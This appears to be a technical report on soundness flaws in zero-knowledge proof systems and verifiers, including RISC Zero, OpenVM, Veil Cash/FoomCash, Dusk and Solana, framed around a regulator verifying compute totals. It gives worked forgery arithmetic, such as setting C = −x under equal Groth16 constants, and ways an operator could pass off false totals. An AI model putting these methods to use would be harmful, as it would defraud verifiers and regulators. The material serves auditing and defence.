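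The proof covers only the program inside the zkVM, called the guest. Sigma Prime's *SP1 zkVM Security Guide* stresses that the surrounding software, called the host, supplies all of the guest's input and that the guest cannot trust that input. A threshold program would therefore need the same checks and public values as a hand-written threshold circuit. If it leaves one out, the zkVM will still produce a valid proof.

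### RISC Zero's missing constraint

On 15 May 2025, Christoph Hochrainer, a researcher at TU Wien, told RISC Zero that he had produced a valid proof that 7 % 5 = 0. The % symbol gives the remainder after division, so the correct answer is 2. HackenProof published his report, which includes the altered prover, as *Proof Forgery* (2025).

The instruction `remu` computes a remainder from two input registers and writes it to an output register. Hochrainer made the prover use the first input register for both inputs, so it calculated 7 % 7, which is 0. The circuit should have rejected the trace because the second input didn't come from the register the instruction named. But rv32im, RISC Zero's circuit for RISC-V instructions, was missing a constraint, and the ordinary verifier accepted the proof. Doing the same with `divu`, the division instruction, always gave 1.

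*Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) describes the tool that found the flaw. The tool writes the same random calculation in two ways, such as a % (b + c) and a % ((c + 0) + b), and puts both in one program that reports whether they agree. It then changes one instruction while the prover is running. If the program reports a mismatch and the proof still verifies, the circuit has accepted a false execution. The test doesn't require the correct result in advance.

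According to RISC Zero's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G3QG-6746-3MG9* (2025), the flaw affected every instruction with three registers in versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.0.2, including ordinary addition, subtraction and comparison. In the trace above, an operator could replace the second input of row 1 with the first, making the chip's usage 130 − 130 = 0. The total would stay at 40, and row 3 would record it as below the limit. By doing this for every chip, the operator could prove a total of zero from genuine signatures on true readings, using the exact program that the regulator had approved.

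In *Circuit Breaker*, an account for the bounty platform HackenProof, Tkachov writes that developers had no way to protect their own applications from the flaw and that a prover could have proved any remainder. The second claim goes further than the published demonstration, but Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore (2026) support it in *Introducing zkvmBlast*. They reproduced the flaw and write that it let a prover forge arbitrary reads from memory, which is where RISC Zero keeps its registers. A 2026 guide by the audit firm Cantina describes the flaw as giving one register two values, but in Hochrainer's example two registers received the same value.

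RISC Zero rated the flaw critical and paid Hochrainer $50,000. The fix, released in version 2.1.0, changed 11 files of circuit code and 32 files in the rest of the zkVM. By the time the advisory appeared on 20 June 2025, RISC Zero had disabled the affected verifiers on blockchains with an emergency stop, which the Aztec contracts lacked. Applications that used RISC Zero's official router moved to the new version automatically, but those connected directly to a verifier had to switch themselves.

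The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2025-52484*, shows a very different score of 2.7, or "low", which GitHub had assigned. The score takes into account that nobody had reported an attack. An agency that ranked its software updates by these scores would have put this one near the bottom.

RISC Zero had another serious flaw in the code that guest programs use to read their input. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-61588*, the host could send a crafted reply that wrote to any location in the guest's memory, and so run its own code inside the guest. The circuit was correct and would have accurately proved the hijacked program's execution. The fix therefore did not change the circuits, but GitLab says developers had to rebuild affected programs and replace the image IDs their applications relied on. A regulator that fixed its threshold program but left the old image ID on its approved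 list would still accept proofs from the faulty version.

### OpenVM's pairing library

The OpenVM flaw was in an optional library that checks pairings, a kind of elliptic-curve calculation, so it affected only programs that used that library. Schnorr signatures and ECDSA, the most widely used type, don't need pairings, so a program that checked chips' signatures of those types would have been safe from this flaw.

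A threshold program would have been exposed if the chips used BLS signatures, which rely on pairings. BLS is a plausible choice because a verifier can combine many signatures into one short check, which would save work with 100,000 chips. The program would also have been exposed if each data centre sent its own proof in Groth16, a common pairing-based proof system, and the program checked those proofs before adding the totals.

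A pairing check produces a number f, raises it to a very large power h, and accepts if the result is 1. Raising f to this power inside a proof takes a lot of computation, so OpenVM had the prover do the hard part outside the proof and supply the answer as a hint. A small example uses whole numbers modulo 97 in place of the real field, with h = 32. Here f^32 = 1 exactly when f is the cube of some number c, so the prover can supply c and the program only has to check that its cube is f. For f = 8, the prover supplies 2 and the check passes. For f = 5, no such c exists and 5^32 leaves a remainder of 35, so a correct check fails.

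The form of the shortcut that OpenVM used has a second hint, u. Simplified, the equation is

f · u = c³

This is safe only if u comes from a set of numbers whose 32nd power is 1, such as 1 and 96, because multiplying by one of these can't turn a false result into a true one. OpenVM never checked that u was in this set. A prover with f = 5 could enter c = 1 and u = 39, since 5 · 39 = 195, which leaves a remainder of 1. For any other f, the prover would set u to 1/f, so it could pass off any BLS signature as valid. The program contained the full calculation as a fallback, but ran it only if the shortcut failed.

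Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that zkao, an AI auditor built by their firm zkSecurity, found the flaw after scanning the code for more than nine and a half hours. The firm had already scanned OpenVM with general-purpose models from two successive generations, but none of the faults those models reported was exploitable. Staff at the firm confirmed zkao's finding before reporting it. The repair tests whether three parts of u are zero. OpenVM included it in version 1.6.0, and NVD's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) rates the flaw 8.7, or "high". The firm published its account on 17 July 2026.

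OpenVM's circuit correctly proved that the program ran as written, but the program accepted any u. This is the same fault as in the square-root example with its first equation deleted, except that OpenVM's missing check belonged in a few lines of Rust.

### Fuzzing six zkVMs

Fuzzing means running software on many automatically generated inputs to see where it fails. Hochrainer's team tested six zkVMs with the fuzzer Arguzz and found eleven bugs in three of them. Three of the bugs let a prover prove something false, and the other eight stopped honest provers from proving something true.

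Wen and colleagues built a more targeted fuzzer, called BEAK. They listed 60 rules that any correct RISC-V zkVM must enforce, such as that a remainder must be smaller than the divisor. For each rule, BEAK chooses programs that stress it, then alters the witness at the step where the rule applies. It counts a bug only if the zkVM's own verifier accepts a complete proof made from the altered witness.

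BEAK found 25 of the 37 known bugs in the tested zkVM versions, in five 24-hour runs for each zkVM. Arguzz found 5 with the same time and hardware. BEAK then found 14 new bugs in the latest development code.

| zkVM | Known bugs | Known bugs BEAK found | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVM | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| SP1 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Jolt | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| RISC Zero | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Nexus | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Pico | 2 | 1 | 6 |
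| Total | 37 | 25 | 14 |

BEAK found no new bugs in Jolt or SP1. This is more reassuring for Jolt, where BEAK had found every known bug, than for SP1, where it had missed seven of nine. The known bugs included the eleven from the Arguzz study, but the only RISC Zero bug on BEAK's list of detections appears to be a mistake in counting cycles. So neither tool seems to have found the flaw behind 7 % 5 = 0 in this test, although Arguzz had originally discovered it. Wen and colleagues explain that BEAK missed 12 bugs because they need coordinated changes in several places or lie in parts specific to one zkVM.

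Three of the new bugs, in OpenVM, RISC Zero and Pico, made it possible to change the register x0, which must always hold zero in RISC-V. Compilers use x0 wherever a program needs a zero, for instance to start a running total. Another bug in Pico was a field overflow in the zkVM itself. Pico uses timestamps to check the order of memory accesses, and that check wrapped around at its prime of about 2^31. In principle, a prover who can disturb this order could make the program read an old value of the running total.

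The developers have patched all 14 bugs, some of which only crash the prover. Wen and colleagues did not build attacks on deployed systems. *Introducing zkvmBlast* reports seven more bugs that could not have produced a false proof, including one that stopped SP1 from proving some valid programs.

These counts exclude faults in the proof systems underneath the circuits. For example, OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) found that a fault in six zkVMs let a prover choose the claimed result to suit the proof.

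### A correct proof of a wrapped total

A zkVM with no bugs will still prove a wrong total if the program's own arithmetic wraps. In a debug build, which developers use for testing, Rust normally stops the program when an integer overflows. ANSSI's *Integer operations*, part of the French cybersecurity agency's guide to Rust, warns that in a release build the value silently wraps instead. Developers normally prove release builds because every extra instruction adds to the computation needed for the proof.

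Suppose a program keeps its total in a 64-bit integer and counts in millions of operations. The EU limit of 10^25 operations is 10^19 units, which fits, since the integer can hold up to about 1.8 × 10^19. An operator that has used 10^26 operations has a total of 10^20 units. The integer wraps five times:

10^20 − 5 × 2^64 = 7,766,279,631,452,241,920

The program computes a total of about 7.8 × 10^24 operations and reports that the operator is below the EU limit, when the true total is ten times the limit. The operator has entered every reading truthfully, and the proof is valid because a RISC-V processor would have given the same answer. Bitcoin's software had the same kind of overflow bug in 2010, but there the false amounts were public.

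Ordinary tests could easily miss the fault. The program handles every total up to 1.8 × 10^25 correctly, so it would reject a test operator whose total was 1.1 or 1.5 times the limit. Above 1.8 × 10^25, slightly more than half of all totals wrap to a figure below the limit.

Other steps in the program can wrap too:

- **Multiplication.** A chip that runs at two billion cycles a second counts about 1.6 × 10^16 cycles in 91 days, which fits in 64 bits. At 500,000 operations per cycle, the product is 7.9 × 10^21, which does not.
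- **Subtraction.** If a chip's counter restarts during the period, the negative difference wraps to a number just below 2^64, which lowers a 64-bit total as it would a total in a field.
- **Conversion.** Rust's `usize` type has 64 bits on a laptop but 32 in a 32-bit zkVM, so a sum can be right in the developer's tests and wrong in the proof. Converting a number to a shorter type with `as` discards its upper bits in every build, including debug builds.

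The Rust Foundation's *Types and Traits*, a draft set of coding guidelines, says developers can turn on overflow checks in release builds but should not rely on that setting, and recommends operations that handle overflow explicitly. A threshold program should stop as soon as anything overflows, because it then can't report a total below the limit. It should also use 128-bit integers for the products and the total. These hold up to 3.4 × 10^38, so the program could count individual operations. On a 32-bit processor, each addition then takes several instructions instead of one or two, which is very little work compared with checking a signature.

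### Custom code or a shared machine

The main advantage of a zkVM is that the regulator needs much less new code that only specialists can check. A threshold program might be a few hundred lines of Rust plus a standard signature library. Ordinary programmers can review it, run it on made-up readings and test it for overflow with standard tools. A hand-written circuit needs separate constraints for each signature check, range check and link between steps, and the Orchard flaw came from one missing link.

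A zkVM also has a published standard to test against. If a zkVM and a reference RISC-V emulator disagree about a program, at least one of them is wrong, whereas a one-off threshold circuit has no second implementation to compare it with. One researcher derived BEAK's 60 rules in about a week, and they apply to all six zkVMs. Popular zkVMs also attract paid audits. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026), two consultants spent four weeks on the first of its four phases.

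By contrast, a production zkVM has hundreds of thousands of constraints, and one missing constraint can affect every program that runs on it. A regulator's threshold proofs would then fail along with the blockchain systems and other regulators' proofs that relied on the same zkVM. Developers also keep changing zkVMs to make them faster. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes a June 2026 rewrite that introduced a critical flaw into a system that had passed an audit and had partial machine-checked proofs.

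Some faults can appear only in large programs. Cantina's audit contest for SP1 listed a known issue in how SP1 counts its table lookups. In a large enough program, the count could wrap around the field prime, which might let a false proof through. A program that checks signatures from 100,000 chips would be unusually large.

The regulator would therefore have to specify the version of the zkVM as well as the program, because an operator could otherwise pick one with a known flaw. When someone discovers a new flaw, the regulator would need to stop accepting the flawed version at once and ask operators to prove their past totals again, as with a custom circuit. Operators could reuse the program and signed readings, although a new version may require a new fingerprint.

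A regulator could also require each operator to prove the total in two zkVMs built by different teams. This would roughly double the proving work, but an operator would need a usable flaw in both zkVMs. The protection would be limited because separate teams can make the same mistakes, as the x0 bugs in OpenVM, RISC Zero and Pico show. It would also not catch a wrapped total, because both zkVMs would prove the same wrapped value.

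## Veil Cash, FoomCash and Dusk: verifiers that accepted forged proofs

Even with a correct threshold circuit, a regulator could accept false totals if the verifier is faulty. In February 2026, hackers emptied two small blockchain projects, Veil Cash and FoomCash, without exploiting any fault in their circuits. Someone had skipped the last step in setting up each verifier, so anyone could forge a proof of any statement without a witness, and the verifier would accept it.

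### Two equal constants

Both projects used Groth16, in which a proof consists of three elliptic-curve points, A, B and C. The verifier combines them with constants from the verifying key by means of pairings, which can compare products of the numbers behind the points without revealing those numbers. In terms of the hidden numbers, the check is

A · B = α · β + x · γ + C · δ

The constants α, β, γ and δ come from the verifying key. The verifier calculates x from the public inputs, so x changes with the statement.

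A forger can copy A = α and B = β from the key, which is public. The first two products then cancel, and the forger needs a C that makes x · γ + C · δ equal zero:

C = −x · (γ / δ)

After a proper setup, nobody knows the ratio γ / δ, so nobody can calculate this C. An honest prover doesn't need the ratio, because they can calculate a correct C from a valid witness and the points in the proving key.

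zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces the fault to snarkjs, the software both projects used for their setup. It starts by giving γ and δ the same placeholder, which in effect is the number 1. The people running the setup should then each multiply δ by a secret random number and delete that number. Nobody did this for Veil Cash or FoomCash. The software exports a verifying key anyway, and honest proofs pass under it. But the ratio is then 1, and the forger only needs C = −x.

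In arithmetic modulo 97, let α be 7, β be 11, and γ and δ both be 1. If the public inputs give x = 83, the forger sets C to −83, which is 14. The left side is 7 · 11 = 77, and the right side is 77 + 83 + 14 = 174, which is also 77 modulo 97. The forger can do the same for any x by setting C to −x.

An operator could forge a threshold proof this way using the correct limit, reporting period and fingerprint of the chip register. The regulator would see the public inputs it expected and a proof that passed verification, even though the operator had never entered a counter reading.

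### Losses and rescues

Veil Cash ran pools on Base, a blockchain linked to Ethereum. In one of them, users deposited 0.1 ether at a time and later withdrew it with a proof that hid which deposit was theirs. Around 20 February, an attacker who had deposited nothing used invented nullifiers to make 29 withdrawals in a single transaction, emptying the pool of 2.9 ether, worth about $5,000. Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that the attacker later returned the money. The security firm Decurity moved another 2.025 ether out of the project's other pools and returned it. zkSecurity's summary puts the loss at 5 ether, which may include this rescue.

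FoomCash, a lottery on Base and Ethereum, had the same fault and held much more money. On 26 February, within days of the first attack, white-hat hackers, who break into systems to protect them or earn rewards, nearly emptied both of its contracts. On Base, a member of zkSecurity's team known as Duha took 99.97 percent of the tokens in ten withdrawals. On Ethereum, Decurity took 99.99 percent in thirty.

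FoomCash had invited the Base withdrawal by offering, since June 2025, about $500,000 in tokens to anyone whose code could take them, with no other rule. According to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof*, the project still demanded that Duha return 90 percent, then dropped the demand. Decurity returned the tokens from Ethereum, less a fee.

Published loss figures range from about $1.5 million to $2.26 million. The highest is from BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026), while QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) gives $1.6 million.

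| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $1.5 million | zkSecurity | The whole incident, with no breakdown |
| $1.6 million | QuillAudits | About $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base |
| $1.8 million | CertiK, quoted by Rekt | An early estimate, with no breakdown |
| $2.26 million | BlockSec and Rekt | Both blockchains: by Rekt's account, $1.84 million returned, $100,000 paid to Decurity and $320,000 kept by Duha |
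| $420,000 | Rekt | What FoomCash did not get back |

The hackers took about 24.3 trillion tokens in all. Estimates for the Base share hardly differ, so the gap between the totals comes mostly from how each source priced the Ethereum tokens.

zkSecurity described the two incidents as the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. That is true only in a narrow sense. The fault was in the verifying keys, not the circuits, and the one hacker who was not a known white hat gave the money back. In 2019, the developers of Tornado Cash, the payment mixer from which Veil Cash copied its design, had used a missing constraint to empty their own contract before anyone else could. And nobody can rule out an earlier attack on Zcash.

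Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil Cash, but the audit did not cover the verifier. After the attacks, the security firm Dedaub searched Ethereum and compatible blockchains for other verifiers with equal constants and found none that held significant funds.

### Secrets left over from the setup

A key with unequal constants can still be unsound, because anyone who knows the number behind δ can calculate the ratio γ / δ and forge proofs just as easily. Projects therefore usually hold a ceremony in which many people each contribute a random number. The key is safe if at least one of them deletes their number.

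PLONK, another widely used proof system, also relies on a secret that someone has to delete. Consensys' *Linea Plonk Verifier* (2023), an audit of the rollup Linea, found that a single party had created the setup parameters. The auditors rated this critical because users had to trust that party to have deleted the secret, which nobody can check from the parameters.

### Dusk's four unchecked values

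Dusk is a blockchain with private payments and its own version of the PLONK proof system. Every row of a PLONK circuit uses the same general equation. Fixed multipliers called selectors turn the equation's terms on or off, so one row can add two numbers while another multiplies them. The selectors describe the circuit and are public.

The prover turns each column of values into a polynomial and commits to it by sending a short fingerprint that it can't later change. Instead of checking the rows one by one, the verifier picks a random point and checks a single equation between the polynomials' values there. For each value it supplies, the prover must also give an opening proof, which shows that the value matches the commitment.

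Dusk's verifier needed the values of four selectors at the random point, and it took them from the prover without an opening proof. The verifying key contained commitments to the true selectors, but the verifier never checked the prover's values against them. Sheoran and Wik, in *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK*, showed that a prover could fill the witness with arbitrary numbers, set three of the selector values to zero and solve for the fourth.

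Suppose that, with everything else settled, the verifier's equation modulo 97 is

12 · q + 40 = 7

If the true selector value q is 3, the left side is 76 and the proof should fail. A prover who can choose q enters 70 instead. Then 12 · 70 + 40 = 880, which leaves a remainder of 7, and the proof passes.

A forger could therefore ignore every constraint in Dusk's payment circuit, including its range checks and the rule that payments must balance. On a private test network, Sheoran and Wik created 2,000 DUSK, the network's currency, from nothing and sent 1,337 of them to an honest user, whose wallet confirmed the payment. All DUSK in existence was worth about $60 million at the time. Dusk corrected the code on 14 February, the day after the report, and released the fix on 27 February. Sheoran and Wik mention no theft, but a theft would have been hard to detect, as in Orchard.

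Three audits of Dusk's software had missed the fault. Sheoran and Wik think reviewers saw the selectors as part of the public circuit and assumed the verifier already had them. The verifier in gnark, for example, uses its own commitments to the selectors and does not take their values from the prover.

### Values chosen after the challenge

A random point protects the verifier only if the prover can't know it in advance. Most systems have no live exchange in which the verifier could pick the point, so both sides use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which calculates the point, called a challenge, by hashing what the prover has sent so far. If the hash omits a value that a later equation uses, the prover can calculate the challenge first and then choose that value to make the equation balance.

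OtterSec found this fault in six systems and published the findings in March 2026. Jolt, Nexus and Ceno did not hash some of the values in the proof. In Nexus, for example, each part of the zkVM produces a sum that accounts for the values it exchanged with the other parts, and the sums must cancel. Because these sums were not hashed, a prover could run a false computation and then solve a few linear equations to make the sums cancel. Cairo-M, Expander and Binius64 did not hash public values, such as the program's inputs and outputs.

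In Expander, the forger balances the equation by changing part of the public input, so an operator would have less room to cheat if the regulator set every public input itself. This would not help against a fault like the one in Nexus, where the forger adjusts values inside the proof.

To show how serious the fault was, OtterSec challenged readers to use the old versions of Jolt and Nexus to prove the false statement that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M and Binius64 fixed the fault within a week of hearing about it, while Expander took about three months and Ceno about four. Each fix needed a line or two of code.

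OtterSec attributes this kind of fault to academic papers, which usually describe a live verifier and so don't list what to hash. In a zkVM with several layers, the developers of each layer may also assume that another layer does the hashing. Trail of Bits had already documented such faults in 2022 in snarkjs, gnark and Dusk's own software.

The Solana blockchain had the same problem twice in 2025 in the program that checks proofs about hidden payments. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* on the April bug reports that the hash omitted several parts of the proof, even though auditors had reviewed the program. Validators, the computers that run the network, installed a fix within three days.

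zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* describes the June bug. It affected a proof that a hidden fee was either a set percentage of the payment or a fixed maximum. In this type of proof, the prover supplies part of the challenge, and the verifier left that part out of a later hash. An attacker could have set any fee and used it to create or destroy tokens. Solana's developers switched off hidden payments the day after the report, and the foundation's account of the June bug, *Post Mortem* (2025), says that there was no known exploit and almost no real use. According to Solana Compass' *Confidential transfers return to Solana mainnet after year long security pause*, the feature came back on 17 June 2026 after further audits.

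Such faults keep appearing. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that SP1's verifier accepted the table dimensions stated in a proof even when they didn't match the data. The flaw affected anyone who checked certain kinds of proof directly with SP1's ordinary Rust verifier, as a regulator might do on its own computers.

### What a regulator could test for

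In all these cases, the verifier used a value from the prover that nothing had fixed. The prover could work out the rest of the equation and then solve for that value, as the Orchard attacker could solve for the false base point. In a sound verifier, a hash or an opening proof prevents this, as does the unknown ratio γ / δ in Groth16.

The Groth16 fault is the easiest to find before accepting any proof. A regulator can compare γ with δ in the verifying key, which takes seconds. It can also try the forgery, as QuillAudits did when it sent an invented proof to FoomCash's live verifier, which returned "true". No test of the key can show whether someone kept a setup secret. But if the regulator takes part in both phases of the ceremony and deletes its own random numbers, it doesn't have to trust any other participant.

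A tester can find the hashing faults by changing a value in an honest proof and checking whether the later challenges change too. Checking only whether the verifier rejects the altered proof is not enough, because even a faulty verifier will almost always reject a random change, just as a circuit without range checks rejects nearly all random counters. Checking the challenges would have exposed the faults in OtterSec's six systems and both Solana bugs. Someone who understands the protocol still has to interpret the results, because a prover can safely send some values after the last challenge.

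That test would have missed the Dusk fault, because Dusk's verifier did hash the selector values. Sheoran and Wik recommend listing every value in the proof and confirming that the verifier either calculates it or checks it against a commitment. A regulator could do this once for each version of its verifier if it has the source code.

If a regulator discovers a fault after accepting proofs, saved copies of the proofs may help it find forgeries. With Dusk's fault, the regulator could calculate the true selector values at each proof's random point and compare them with the values in the proof. Saved copies don't help when the Groth16 constants are equal, because a careful forger can randomise A and B and adjust C so that the forgery looks just like an honest proof.

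Machine-checked proofs have done little so far to protect verifiers. Kolozyan and colleagues describe the best result as a proof that the verifier contract of the rollup ZKsync Era matches its specification, but nobody has proved that the specification is sound.

A regulator can also do everything right and still depend on cryptography that later fails. *Assume it's cooked* (White) reports that on 6 December 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers warned that BN254, the elliptic curve used by the Veil Cash and FoomCash verifiers, "should now be treated as insecure". The researchers didn't say what the weakness was or what an attack would cost. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that today's computers are enough for an attack. Tornado Cash, which held about $491 million, can't change its contracts, so the foundation advised users to withdraw their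 money.

A new threshold proof should therefore not rely on this curve. The range-check arithmetic would work equally well in another field of similar size.

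## What audits and automated tools find, and what they miss

The 2024 survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, the fullest record of faults in proof systems, covers 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits, 23 in the software that makes and checks proofs, 13 in the surrounding applications, and 6 in compilers. In total, 124 (88 percent) broke soundness, 14 affected honest provers, and 3 leaked private data.

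Of the 99 circuit faults, 95 were missing or weak constraints. In 34 of the 99, developers translated a rule wrongly into equations. In 25, the circuit didn't constrain its inputs, for example to the bit length that LessThan needs. In 14, the program assigned a value that no equation checked, as with the base point in Orchard. Only 8 are listed as field arithmetic errors, where a sum or a bit pattern wraps around the prime. That figure is probably too low, because a missing range check on a counter could also be counted as a missing input constraint.

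The survey provides little evidence of what auditors miss, because audits supplied 101 of its 141 cases, including 86 of the 99 in circuits. In the survey, only five of the 75 audits that reported faults of this kind had used a tool built for zero-knowledge circuits.

### How the tools work

Most of these tools read Circom, and the simplest look for suspicious patterns in the source code. Circomspect, from Trail of Bits, flags every place where a program assigns a value without adding a constraint. It would flag the line that supplies the root in the square-root example. But sound circuits contain such lines too. Circomlib's IsZero circuit outputs y = 1 if x is zero and y = 0 otherwise. The prover supplies a helper value z, and the circuit checks two equations:

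y = 1 − x · z

x · y = 0

If x isn't zero, the second equation forces y to be 0. If x is zero, the first forces y to be 1 whatever z is, so the prover gains nothing by changing z. Takahashi, Jana and colleagues (2025) note in *zkFuzz* that pattern-matching tools flag this circuit anyway.

Other tools use an SMT solver, a program that either finds values meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exist. Picus uses one to ask whether two witnesses can have the same inputs but different outputs. Takahashi and colleagues describe a faulty circuit from a real library that halves a number and rounds down. It has an input x, an output y and a remainder b:

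b = x − 2y

b · (1 − b) = 0

The second equation forces b to be 0 or 1. To test the circuit, the tool copies both equations with the same x but new unknowns y′ and b′, and adds the condition that y and y′ differ. If the remainders b and b′ were equal, y and y′ would be too, so one remainder must be 0 and the other 1.

Let p = 11 and x = 7. With b = 1, 2y = 6 and y = 3, which is correct. With b′ = 0, 2y′ = 7 mod 11, so y′ = 9, because 18 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The solver returns both witnesses, so the developer gets a concrete attack as well as a warning.

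A range check that keeps y below 4 rejects the 9. With that check in place, the solver proves that no x has two valid outputs, so the circuit is deterministic.

### Why a uniqueness test passes a wrapped sum

In the toy threshold circuit with p = 251, three slots add up to a total. The same query gives

total = c1 + c2 + c3

total′ = c1 + c2 + c3

with the condition that the two totals differ. Both equal the same expression, so the solver correctly reports that no solution exists. When the operator enters 40, 30 and 226, the circuit allows only one total, 45, and that total is false.

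A tool could treat the counters as part of the witness instead of as inputs, but a uniqueness test would still find nothing. A threshold circuit only requires the total to be below the limit, so it has no output that could take two values. Takahashi and colleagues found a real circuit that was meant to check that one input was the hash of another. Its developer had written the check as a Circom assertion, which adds no constraint, so any two numbers passed. A uniqueness test could not catch this bug because the circuit had no output.

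zkSecurity's *Bug Hunt*, an account of the firm's first AI auditing tool, describes another deterministic circuit that accepted false statements. A library from the Ethereum research team PSE computed the root of a Merkle tree. At each level, the circuit took a node n, its sibling m and a selector s, and hashed this pair:

left = (m − n) · s + n

right = (n − m) · s + m

The node goes on the left when s = 0 and on the right when s = 1, but no constraint forced s to be 0 or 1.

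Suppose, in the toy field, that a tree contains the pair 20 and 30, and a prover wants to show falsely that it contains 7. The prover sets the sibling to 43 and the selector to 91. The left value is 36 · 91 + 7 = 3,283, which is 20 modulo 251, and the right value is 30 by the same method. The circuit therefore hashes the genuine pair and gets the genuine root. In a threshold proof, an operator could use this to make an invented reading appear to be in its filed log, or its own key appear to be on the list of registered chips. The circuit is still deterministic, because each choice of leaf, siblings and selectors gives only one root.

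To catch these faults, someone has to write down which values are allowed. CIVER, another solver-based tool, checks a circuit against conditions its user states. For the toy sum, the condition would be that every slot holds a number from 0 to 63. The solver then looks for a witness that satisfies the equations but breaks the condition, and finds one with 226 in the third slot.

The tool gives a wrong answer if the person writes the wrong condition. For example, if they allow 7 bits for the gap between the total and the limit, the tool will approve the unsafe toy circuit in which three counters of 63 passed under a limit of 50. The person must also state the range as something the circuit has to enforce. If they state it as an assumption about the inputs, the tool won't check it and will never try 226.

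Takahashi and colleagues' fuzzer, zkFuzz, doesn't need stated conditions. It leaves the constraints unchanged and alters the program that computes the witness, for example by replacing an assigned value with a random one. It then runs the original and altered programs on the same inputs. If the altered program produces a different output that still satisfies the constraints, the circuit is under-constrained. In each round, zkFuzz tries 30 altered programs on 30 sets of inputs, and in the next it favours the programs that came closest to satisfying the constraints.

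zkFuzz also reports a fault when the original program stops with an error but the constraints accept the same input. More than half of the faults it found were of this type. A developer who writes an assertion that every counter is below 2^80 has added no constraint, but has given the fuzzer a rule to test. The fuzzer is also likely to try the right inputs, because it draws half of its values from the hundred numbers just below the prime. Such a value subtracts at most 100 from the total, so it passes the final comparison.

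If nobody wrote such an assertion, the program and the constraints both add the counters in the field. Their results agree, so the circuit has no fault by zkFuzz's definition.

### Six tools on 70 real faults

In July 2026, Kolozyan and colleagues published the first large test of such tools on faults from audits and public disclosures. They took the 29 Circom faults in the 2024 survey's data and added 41 high-severity ones, for a total of 70. They ran six open-source tools on the faulty code alone, in a minimal wrapper, and on the original projects, of which only 56 still compiled. Each tool had ten minutes per circuit.

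On isolated code, at least one tool caught 32 of the 70 faults, or 45.7 percent. On whole projects, the tools together caught 11 of 56, or 19.6 percent.

| Root cause | Caught in isolated code | Caught in whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input constraints | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Rule wrongly translated into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
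| Value assigned but not constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Specification wrongly implemented | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The paper's text gives 20 percent for assigned but unconstrained values in whole projects, but its table gives 2 of 5, or 40 percent. The table is more likely to be right, because its column adds up to the reported total of 11.

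Missing input constraints and field arithmetic are the two groups of faults that matter most for a wrapped sum. In whole projects, the tools caught 4 of the 22 faults in these groups. The 22 include four field-arithmetic faults, which are too few to give a reliable rate for that group.

Many runs produced no answer. CIVER caught 20 faults in isolated code, but it failed with an error on 26 circuits and timed out on 14. Most timeouts came from solver queries. Takahashi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a circuit is under-constrained is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every circuit. Circomspect never timed out, but it caught only one fault.

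Kolozyan and colleagues used only modes that need no human input, so they did not test how CIVER performs when someone states the correct ranges. They also did not measure false alarms, though they noticed that Circomspect and an older tool, Ecne, produced many. The Takahashi team counted false alarms on 354 circuits. Circomspect correctly flagged 51 faults and raised 52 false alarms. Picus raised no false alarms but found at most 20 faults, all in circuits with fewer than 100 constraints.

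zkFuzz found 66 of the 69 faults in that test without a false alarm, but this figure isn't comparable with the 45.7 percent. The 69 were the faults that at least one of the competing tools had flagged, so any fault that every tool missed was left out. The tests also seem to have scored tools differently. The Takahashi team gave a tool credit for correctly calling a circuit unsafe, while Kolozyan and colleagues checked its report against the known fault. This may explain part of the difference in Circomspect's results.

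zkFuzz found 38 previously unreported faults, and developers have confirmed 18 of them. One was in a project that checks biometric passports. The circuit split the day of the month into tens and ones without range checks, so a prover could write the 4th as one ten and −6 ones. A threshold circuit that converts operations into larger units also needs range checks on the quotient and remainder.

A threshold circuit for 100,000 chips would have millions of constraints, and the Takahashi team already counts 10,000 constraints as very large. The circuit's designer could instead run the tools on a version with three slots. This version would have the same links between signatures, readings and the total, so a constraint missing from every slot would be missing there too. It would not show faults that depend on the number of chips, such as honest totals that exceed the field's prime.

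Kolozyan and colleagues also surveyed 48 people who work on these systems, 36 of them developers and researchers and 12 auditors. They had contacted 200 people, mostly through personal connections. About 80 percent of each group said they review code by hand. More than half of the developers said the tools took a lot of effort to adopt.

Respondents had more confidence in the tools than the test results support. Seventy-eight percent thought tools adequately covered arithmetic faults, although the six tools had caught only half of those faults in isolated code and a quarter in whole projects. The comparison is inexact because respondents could also count AI models as tools. Only 5 percent thought tools adequately covered faults in how a proof connects to the rest of a system, such as Aztec Connect reading a transaction count from outside the proof.

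### What an audit covers

In May 2026, after more than 100 audits of zero-knowledge systems, zkSecurity wrote in *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* that the most valuable bugs still came from human audits, and that the bugs found in paid audits were deeper than those that became public. About three weeks later, Hornby and an AI model found the missing constraint in Orchard, which human reviewers had overlooked in 2021.

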